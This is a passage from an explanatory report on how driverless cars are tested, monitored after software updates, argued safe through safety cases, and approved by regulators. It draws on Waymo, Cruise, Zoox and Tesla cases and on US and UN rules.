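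Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This compares only reactions, and by Waymo's figures the car reacted very well. But a careful driver might have approached more slowly, since it was drop-off time and there were children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a small difference in speed matters. By Waymo's figures, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just before reaching her.

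A scenario test can miss this if it fixes the approach speed and scores only what happens after the child appears. Testers would need to start the scenario further back and let the software set the car's speed. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

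### Emergency scenes and whole fleets

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a shortcoming in the design. He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The agency asked to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference by end of July*, the letter named no company, but its details pointed towards Waymo.

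Developers can test for these emergency scenes by putting flares, cones, smoke and a fire engine on a track and observing where the car goes. Judging the result is harder than describing the test, because the right response may be to stop, reverse or follow a firefighter's gesture. Developers already had plenty of material for such tests from incidents that San Francisco's fire department had reported years earlier.

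Some problems appear only when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that so many asked at once that some answers came late. Suppose 300 cars each need one minute of a worker's time at the same time, and 20 workers are on duty. The last car gets its answer after 15 minutes, while a test with a single car would show a one-minute delay. Developers can test for this by simulating the whole fleet and its remote staff during a power cut.

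*NHTSA to robotaxi makers*, a commentary by the design company ZURB, describes another problem with Waymo's fleet around 4 July 2026, when cars ran out of charge while idling in holiday traffic and needed towing, which left other drivers stuck for hours. A low battery that would be a minor fault in one car on a clear road becomes serious when many cars are stuck in the same jam.

### What the cases have in common

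The common conclusion that developers failed to test well-known situations fits some of these cases better than others. It fits Tempe, where Uber trained its operators for the situation that its software could not handle. It also fits the emergency scenes and two earlier recalls: Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which followed collisions with gates and chains, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which concerned the movement of articulated vehicles. It fits the school buses less well, because Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for them before an update broke that behaviour. It only partly fits the Cruise crash. Few people would have predicted that sequence of events, and Cruise's staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed it, but any driver knows not to move a car after hitting someone who may be underneath.

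Another common conclusion is that companies test how their cars behave after a collision less than how they avoid one. Cruise's record supports this, because the company needed about three weeks of data review and simulation after the crash to work out when its cars might pull over wrongly, which suggests that nobody had studied the question thoroughly before. But Cruise's crash is the only one of these cases in which the car's behaviour after the impact made the injuries worse. In Santa Monica, the car stayed still until a person directed it to move.

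Cars with the same software share its faults, so Cruise and Waymo each listed 100% of the recalled units as defective. But the cars do not necessarily fail at the same time. The 12 school bus citations were spread over seven weeks because each car had to meet a bus in circumstances that triggered the fault. The power cut affected many cars within hours because it put them all in the same situation. Releasing an update in stages can limit the harm from a shared fault, but it does little against an event that affects many cars at once if every car already runs the same software.

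Cruise's car pulled over, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses, because both were following rules meant to keep them from obstructing others. NHTSA now wants driverless cars to get out of the way of emergency services more reliably. Developers who strengthen that behaviour will have to check that it does not make a car move when it should stay still.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Cruise estimated that the fault in its own vehicles could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. If every such Cruise collision caused a serious injury, this fault alone would add serious-injury crashes at 5% to 47%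 of the human rate. The fault could therefore account for a small or a large part of the risk, and a detailed account of one crash cannot narrow that range.

The missing test also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Before October 2023, a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another was one of countless unlikely scenarios, and a developer could not have staged them all. Tests of general rules, such as staying still after hitting something unidentified, are more useful because they do not require developers to predict the exact scenario.

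Crash and recall records leave out the failures that testing prevented. When engineers find a fault in simulation and fix it before release, there is no crash, no citation and usually no public report. A company may have a long list of recalls because it tests badly or because it looks hard for faults after release, and the list alone doesn't show which.

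## Monitoring in service and validation after updates

Test results describe one version of a car, under the conditions that existed during the tests. Waymo's school bus fault came from a software release, and Sifakis and Harel note that changing critical software over the air departs from standard engineering practice. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power and a Tesla update that often disabled Autopilot. Owners can also decline updates, so cars of the same model may run many different versions of the software. If ten control computers in a car can each run either the old or the new software, there are 1,024 possible combinations.

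A vehicle's surroundings also change, as cities rebuild junctions and people start riding new kinds of scooter. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may step out in front of them more often. Last year's figures on pedestrian behaviour would then be too optimistic, even if the software had not changed.

### Which tests to repeat

Regression testing usually starts from the change. Ebert and Weyrich's method follows dependencies between components, and older methods trace an edit through the source code. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) notes that a retrained module, unlike source code, has no edited line for engineers to trace.

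Developers can instead select tests by behaviour. Bombarda and colleagues, some of whom work at General Motors, simulated cruise control and lane keeping on seven vehicle models. Their 224 tests take 59 hours to run. They ranked the tests by how narrowly the old software passed them. If the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one ahead, a test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres ranks above one in which it never fell below 60. Across five updates, running only the selected tests saved up to 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8% of the failures. Three hours of computing is a small saving for missing a fifth of the failures, so the ranking seems more useful for deciding which tests to run first than which to leave out. It also works best when the same tests stay close to failing after an update, which may not happen after retraining.

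*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tests an update by searching for scenarios in which the new version does worse than the old one. The search scores each scenario by how much more the new version breaks an expected relation, such as that the car should still yield to a pedestrian when it starts to rain.

### Negative flips

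A negative flip is a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose developers test two versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 images, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 3% of all cases and broke 2%, for a net gain of one point. An update that fixed 1% and broke nothing would have had the same accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the flip rate (here 2%) by the new error rate (here 4%) to get the share of errors that the update introduced, which in this case is half. The update is probably still worth having if the 200 broken cases are scattered blurry images, but it is not worth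 having if most of them are people in wheelchairs.

Flips occur even when nobody intends to change anything. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies that replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of all the images.

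In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov retrained a neural network that recognises attacks in computer traffic, using twice as much data. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that the earlier version had classified correctly. These regressions made up about 46% of the remaining errors, though they were under 0.5% of all test cases.

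Bloomfield and colleagues are most concerned about how this affects a car with two sensing systems. Suppose the lidar misses 100 people in a million encounters and the camera network catches 99 of those 100. After retraining, the camera network misses fewer people overall but catches only 90 of the 100. Together, the two systems now miss ten people in a million instead of one, so the car is more dangerous even though the camera network improved and the lidar did not change. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this in a car, but they found nothing to rule it out. Developers therefore need to recheck the two systems together after retraining either one.

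### Reducing the flips

Yan and colleagues lowered the flip rate with *focal distillation*, which penalizes the new network during training when its outputs differ from the old network's. The penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old network classified correctly. They also tried ensembles that average the outputs of 16 networks.

Adding new categories makes flips more common. If a detector learns to distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians, it will mislabel some people it used to label correctly. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the network has to learn the old categories by a wider margin. They remove the bonus when the network goes into use. They also train the network to imitate both the old network and a separately trained new one, to limit the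 loss of accuracy on the new categories.

| Update | Method | Flips without it | Flips with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, retrained (ImageNet) | Focal distillation | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Same design, retrained (ImageNet) | Ensembles of 16 | 6.44% | 1.70% |
| New categories (ImageNet) | Preserved margins | 9.15% | 6.02% |
| New categories (CIFAR100) | Preserved margins | 14.04% | 9.26% |

ImageNet and CIFAR100 contain everyday photographs, so the percentages do not apply to images from a car's cameras. Focal distillation raised the overall error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. An ensemble of 16 models needs about 16 times as much computing as a single model.

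None of the methods reduced regressions to zero. Copying the old network would, but it would not improve anything. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, found the same trade-off at Fujitsu when they repaired a classifier of car images by adjusting a small number of its weights. When they allowed no regressions on the training and test images, the number of successful repairs fell to about zero or one. They add that nobody can guarantee the absence of regressions on images outside the test set. A developer can only limit how frequent they are likely to be. If the new version handles 3,000 independent encounters that the old version also handled, the regression rate on such encounters is below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

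Developers could also keep the old network and consult it when the new one is likely to have regressed. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried this with language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared several warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift between the versions' outputs, and none worked best for every task or update. A car would also have to run both networks at once.

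### Replay, shadow mode and staged release

Replaying recorded drives through new software works well for testing perception, but not once the new version would have driven differently, because the recorded road users do not react. If the new software brakes a little earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit it in the replay because it still follows its recorded path.

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested one planner in replayed traffic and in simulated traffic that reacts. The planner's car was hit from behind 60 times in replay and twice in the reactive simulation. Many of the 60 collisions were artefacts of replay, though some happened because the car failed to start at a green light. Replay also hid a fault in the planner, which had learned to set off when the cars around it moved, as they always do in a recording. The simulated drivers had also learned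 from recordings and had the same fault, so in the reactive simulation they sometimes stayed put, and the number of cases in which the planner's car was too passive rose from 32 to 124.

Reactive traffic has improved since then, but it is not yet reliable. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) selected 2,636 scenes in which the car leaves its recorded path and forces others to respond. Replayed traffic hit the car in 83% of them, a figure that reflects how they chose the scenes. The best learned model cut the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the car and were at fault from 0.98 to 0.14. Another model, SMART, caused about 11 times as many such collisions when the car moved independently as when SMART controlled the car too. Tests in which one model controls both the car and the traffic make simulated traffic look more capable than it is.

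In *shadow mode*, the new software runs in a real car and receives live sensor data, but does not control the steering or brakes. Engineers compare its decisions with what the driver or the current software did. The data are up to date and nobody is at risk. But as in replay, the new software's decisions don't affect what happens next. Engineers can learn that the new version would have braked half a second later, but not how a cyclist ahead would have responded.

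Only a release can show how an update performs in service, and developers limit the risk by updating a few cars first. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and engineers need a week to notice the error and withdraw the update. A fleet of 3,000 cars would make about 31 such errors in that week. If only 30 cars have the update, the expected number is 0.3. Detection is slower, however, because those 30 cars would need 67 days to have a 95% chance of making the error at least once. A staged release can therefore catch frequent faults while few cars have the update, but it provides little evidence about rare faults until most of the fleet has it.

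### A simple controller in reserve

Since some faults will get through, developers also build in protection that acts during the drive. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and works in a repeating cycle:

1. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, proposes a command.
2. A simple safety controller, which engineers have verified thoroughly, computes its own command.
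3. A monitor predicts what would happen if the machine obeyed the complex controller for one more interval and the safety controller from then on.
4. If the machine would stay safe, a switch passes on the complex controller's command. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the prediction in step 3. For example, suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards a wall 14.5 metres away, and its safety controller can slow it at 4 m/s². The complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The drone would move 1.01 metres, reach 10.2 m/s and need another 13 metres to stop, 14 metres in total, so the switch allows the command. A tenth of a second later, the wall is 13.5 metres away and the complex controller repeats the command. The drone would now need 14.5 metres, so the safety controller brakes and the drone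 stops half a metre from the wall. Whatever the complex controller commands, the drone will not hit the wall, provided that it can slow at 4 m/s² and has measured the distance correctly.

The Boeing 777 uses the same idea, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, runs alongside its sophisticated flight controller and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones, where cyberattacks can also trigger the switch to the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the requirement to verify the backup controller beforehand with checks during operation. In a case study, these checks prevented collisions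 in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Simplex suits software that changes often, because developers can retrain the complex controller without repeating the proof about the simple one. But the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers in a car depend on the same list of objects, neither will brake for a pedestrian missing from it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture to perception. Using a separate sensor does not necessarily solve the problem either. In golf cart trials described in the same collection of notes by Bloomfield and others, a modified cart used lidar as the safety monitor for the camera's blind spot. The lidar failed to detect some obstacles there or misjudged their distance, and the simulations had not revealed the problem.

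### Recognising the unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that estimates how much the current input differs from the training data. A simple version uses the network's confidence. If the network gives "pedestrian" 40%, "cyclist" 35% and "lorry" 25%, the input is probably unusual. Other versions measure how far the network's internal values are from those it produced on the training data, or how much the outputs of several networks differ.

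These signals take overlapping values in good and bad cases. Yan and colleagues measured uncertainty as disagreement within an ensemble. It was higher for images that became negative flips, but not by enough to separate them from the rest. Sheng and Lu's more recent comparison also gave little reason to expect one signal to work for every purpose. Both studies concerned errors after an update rather than unfamiliar scenes, so they are only indirect evidence about these detectors.

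The overlap is a bigger problem when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes. Unfamiliar scenes are also not always dangerous. The detector may flag a strange advertisement on a lorry but miss a police officer with a raised hand, who may look much like an ordinary pedestrian.

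The car's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector. The minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill. This is sensible in a quiet street but can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in the path of an ambulance, as the robotaxis that blocked traffic showed. If false alarms stopped a car once every 1,000 miles, and one stop in 1,000 led to a crash, the stops alone would cause one crash per million miles, compared with the 1.28 from all causes that IIHS counted for Waymo's cars. A milder response, such as slowing down or leaving a larger gap, does less harm when the alarm is false, and developers can keep the full stop for alarms that persist. They also have to validate the manoeuvre in the traffic where the car will carry it out.

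### Checking the safety argument in service

Every safety case rests on assumptions that can stop being true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement, with a limit, that shows whether one of these assumptions still holds. The number of crashes is a poor indicator by itself because it reveals problems late. A better indicator counts events that contradict the safety case, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

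The RSS proof in the earlier example assumed that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Suppose the safety case accepts that this will be wrong once in 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week should then record about 20 such events. If it records 35, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a count that high in only about one week in 700. Perhaps newer cars have better brakes, or the fleet has moved to busier roads. Either way, engineers learn without waiting for a collision that they need to revise the assumption. A similar rise in incidents led Waymo's engineers to the school bus fault.

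Indicators can leave out a car's detection failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record the miss. Developers can look for such misses by comparing sensors, or by having people or slower, more powerful software review a sample of the recordings. They also have to choose what to count. Sifakis and Harel cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, which gives an idea of how many assumptions a full set of indicators would have to cover.

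### Agreeing changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices face a similar problem, because software that reads scans can improve with new data, but each significant change may need new authorisation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

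For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on images from new scanners, provided that it finds at least 90% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans and does no worse than the old version for any age group. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The manufacturer has to commit to the pass mark before it knows the result, which removes the temptation to lower it afterwards.

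US federal road safety law has no equivalent, since manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal agency approves driving updates beforehand. The idea would be easiest to apply to perception. A carmaker could commit to a maximum miss rate for each group of road users and a maximum rate of negative flips, and test every version on reserved recordings. Changes to driving behaviour are harder to cover, because no fixed set of recordings can show whether the new behaviour is safe. A plan can also miss side effects. Waymo's August 2025 release might have passed a protocol that checked only the predictions the release had changed, because the danger arose in an older feature.

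## How the evidence is combined and who judges it

A developer releasing a new version of a car may have proofs about its planner, thousands of simulated scenarios, some track tests and the crash record of earlier versions. None of these is enough alone, and nobody can add them up into one score. The developer uses a safety case to explain how they fit together. The *claims* are what the developer wants to show, the *evidence* is the test results, analyses and records, and the *arguments* are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the new UN rules, contrasts this approach with a single performance figure that every vehicle would have to reach.

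### A safety case for a left turn

In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. Suppose a developer claims that its car makes this turn with acceptably low risk on city streets with a 35 mph limit. The car takes five seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and its planner waits if any vehicle is due to arrive within six seconds. At 35 mph a vehicle covers 94 metres in six seconds, so the developer requires the car to detect vehicles up to 100 metres away.

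The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones that engineers can test. For each claim, the last column of the table gives a doubt that would defeat it if justified. Safety engineers call this doubt a *defeater*.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles within 100 metres | Recorded encounters kept out of the training data | The recordings contain hardly any motorcycles |
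| The planner waits if a detected vehicle is due within six seconds | Mathematical proof | The proof assumes that oncoming drivers do not accelerate |
| The car clears the lane in five seconds | Track tests on dry and wet surfaces | The test cars were empty, and a full car pulls away more slowly |
| The parts work together in traffic | Scenario tests and automated searches in simulation | Simulated drivers never slow down to wave the car through |
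| The assumptions still hold after release | Monitoring in service | The car cannot record a vehicle that it failed to detect |

The evidence also has to be strong enough for the number of turns the fleet makes. A test of 3,000 encounters without a miss is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 0.1%. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet ten oncoming vehicles a day would miss about 30 a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million encounters without a miss. The fleet's crash record is more direct evidence about the main claim, but it combines left turns with all other driving and comes mostly from older software.

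An argument can fail even when all its evidence is correct. Suppose drivers on one of these streets often do 50 mph. A vehicle just over 100 metres away, not yet detected, would then arrive in 4.5 seconds, half a second before the car has cleared the lane. The detector met its requirement, but the developer was wrong to derive the 100-metre figure from the speed limit. The developer could extend the detection range to about 135 metres, keep the car away from that street, or measure how fast people drive there and show that the danger is rare enough.

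The safety argument can also be missing a whole branch. If a pedestrian steps onto the crossing in the side street, the car will stop for her, possibly across the oncoming lane. The developer therefore needs another claim, with supporting evidence, that the car does not start the turn until it has room to finish it.

### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case for the complete product, including maintenance, remote support and the behaviour of people around it. It gives long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify omitting, along with examples of common mistakes. Someone independent of the people who wrote the case must then assess it. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for driving. Because the developer chooses its own acceptance criteria, conformity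 with UL 4600 indicates a thorough argument but does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Under it, developers start from a requirement for the vehicle and derive requirements for the AI component and its data. They analyse how the component could produce a dangerous output, test the component, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component in service.

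AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each with a template for the argument. For the network that detects oncoming vehicles, they would go roughly like this:

1. *Scope.* The developer states what the car needs from the network, which is to detect oncoming vehicles before a left turn.
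2. *Requirements.* Engineers turn this need into something they can test, such as a maximum miss rate at up to 100 metres, by day and night.
3. *Data.* They show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Motorcycles belong here, and the developer has to justify how many there are.
4. *Learning.* They record how they designed and trained the network, and why they chose this version.
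5. *Verification.* They test it on data that its developers have not seen.
6. *Deployment.* They check that it works in the car, and that the system copes when an input breaks one of the assumptions.

The York method, AMLAS, makes it harder to overlook motorcycles, but it would not reveal that 100 metres is too short a range. That figure comes from the analysis of the whole vehicle, and AMLAS does not check it.

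MISRA, a group best known for its programming rules for cars, published guidelines for safety arguments in 2019 that covered only ISO 26262. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) has a broader scope. It treats personal transport as a service, with claims about development, manufacturing, operation and maintenance, and decommissioning. This suits a robotaxi, whose safety also depends on depots and remote staff.

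### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Waymo staff, starts from the claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It divides the hazards into those that arise from the vehicle's hardware and design, from its driving behaviour, and from the running of the service. For each, Waymo chooses measurements and targets. Reviewers then work down from the main claim to check the reasoning, and up from the evidence to check that each result is trustworthy.

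A second paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), explains how this applies to a particular software release. Engineers assess the software against separate criteria, including collision avoidance tests, predicted crash risk, traffic rules and cybersecurity. Before release, they can only predict crash risk, mostly from simulation. Senior staff review the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, Waymo compares the predictions with what happens on the road.

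An invented example shows why the criteria are separate. A candidate lowers the predicted rate of injury crashes from 0.80 to 0.72 per million miles, but raises the predicted rate of injury crashes with cyclists from 0.01 to 0.02. Over ten million miles, releasing it would prevent 0.8 injury crashes overall and add 0.1 with cyclists. A developer that looked only at the total would release it, while one that required every group of road users to be at least as safe as before would hold it back and accept more injuries in the meantime. The measurements alone can't determine which decision is right, so the reviewers need to choose an acceptance criterion before they see the results.

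Waymo applies these criteria to itself, and its process can miss problems. The August 2025 release that led to the school bus recall presumably went through such a review. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has told the public less. According to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*, Zoox's August 2026 framework covers hardware, software and operations and aims to find the root causes of failures, but the company had not said whether it would share the results.

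### Confirmation bias and confidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. The usual example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case should have identified the danger and that it left many hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

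Robotaxi developers face a similar temptation to stop searching once every box in the diagram contains a test report, when they have to finish a safety case before a launch date. The left turn case would then look complete even if nobody had measured how fast people drive.

There is also no reliable way to calculate how much confidence a finished safety case deserves. If the five claims in the table are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. If an engineer splits each claim in two and gives each half a 95% chance, the result falls to 60%, although nothing about the car has changed. The claims are also not independent, because one wrong assumption about speed can undermine several of them. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that they could produce implausible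 results. They recommended against relying on these methods until someone had validated them.

Independent assessment is one response to concerns about bias. An outsider has less invested in the design and may ask questions the team didn't think of. But the developer usually pays the assessor, and independence doesn't help if the assessor doesn't read closely. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported it without checking the work properly.

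Another reply is to record doubts in the safety case itself. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record each one with their answer to it. A reader can then see which doubts the team considered and notice if one is missing, such as the possibility that drivers exceed the speed limit. Unresolved doubts stay in the case as residual risks, which someone has to accept explicitly.

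Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a safe car passes a certain track test 99% of the time and a car with a dangerous flaw passes it 90% of the time. An assessor who starts out thinking both equally likely should be only 52% confident that the car is safe after it passes. If an automated search would expose the flaw 95% of the time, a clean result raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 95%. These percentages are hard to obtain, but even rough ones discourage a team from collecting hundreds of tests that almost any car would pass. Assessors using this method still can't list a defeater that nobody has thought of, so the monitoring branch matters.

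### Who approves a driverless car

A safety case persuades only if someone competent is free to reject it. Who that is depends on where the car drives.

| Place | Who decides before the car carries the public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer; the regulator, NHTSA, if the car needs an exemption | In force, while NHTSA revises its equipment standards |
| Countries that apply the new UN regulation | The approval authority of any one of them | Not yet in force |
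| European Union | A national approval authority | In force, with limits on numbers |
| United Kingdom | The government | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | The government | Mandatory standard awaiting approval when last reported in June |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. A manufacturer can therefore correctly certify a car whose software drives badly. It may also be unable to certify a car without a brake pedal, even if the car drives well.

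Zoox ran into the second problem. Its robotaxi has two benches that face each other and no driving controls. Zoox first certified the vehicle itself, then withdrew the certification after an NHTSA investigation, according to the Reuters journalist Abhirup Roy. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave it an exemption for commercial service. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). It limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, while Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year. In ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), a lawyer for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complains that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plans.

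Tesla took the other route with its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the car meets every applicable standard, which avoids the limit on vehicle numbers. Tesla began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how much it depends on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

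A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, with fines of up to $139 million for failing to answer. The brake standard requires a foot control, so NHTSA asked how Tesla had established compliance with each standard, and whether it had fitted temporary controls for certification and then removed them. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version contains no information. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, NHTSA had not said that the car breaks any standard, and its chief counsel can still require Tesla to release a public version.

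The audit may take a long time to settle even the narrow question of equipment. Philip Koopman told Roy that regulators could take years to resolve a "creative interpretation" of the standards while the cars stay on the road. Former NHTSA officials said a dispute could go to court, where the agency has not always won. State rules do not necessarily provide a separate check. Those in Texas rely on the federal system, which itself relies on the manufacturer. Texas has required operators to have authorisation since May 2026, but Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026) reports that operators declare their own compliance with the federal rules.

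NHTSA is rewriting the standards after a research project that it says examined 81 of them. The agency has begun eight rulemakings, on subjects that include brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026). These changes would make cars like the Cybercab easier to certify, but they would not test how well the cars drive. Requirements for driving are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 NHTSA submitted an outline to the UN working group on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies, remote assistance and conduct after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

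### Approval under the UN rules

Under type approval, an authority has to approve a model before anyone can sell it. In June 2026, the UN forum voted for two versions of the same technical rules. The first, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. The second is a template for national law under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these members is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the template, or to tell the forum in writing why it cannot.

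Even after the vote, Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, so no manufacturer could hold an approval under it in December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, and otherwise takes effect on adoption. Objections on that scale seem unlikely, since The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries that took part in the vote supported it unanimously.

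A manufacturer must submit a safety case and show that it manages safety properly throughout the company. The authority audits both, including the analysis behind the choice of scenarios, and can carry out tests to confirm the results. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and real driving, and the manufacturer must report on safety after release. Japan's representative explained at a UN meeting in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

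This makes the authority's job harder than it is with ordinary equipment. An official can check a headlamp by measuring its brightness. In the left turn example, an official who watched the track tests would see the car pass every one, and would find the flaw only by asking where the 100 metres came from. Under mutual recognition, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks, so a weak assessment in one country could put cars with the same flaw on the road in many. When Switzerland asked which authorities must have the competence the regulation requires, the British representative replied that only those granting approvals need it.

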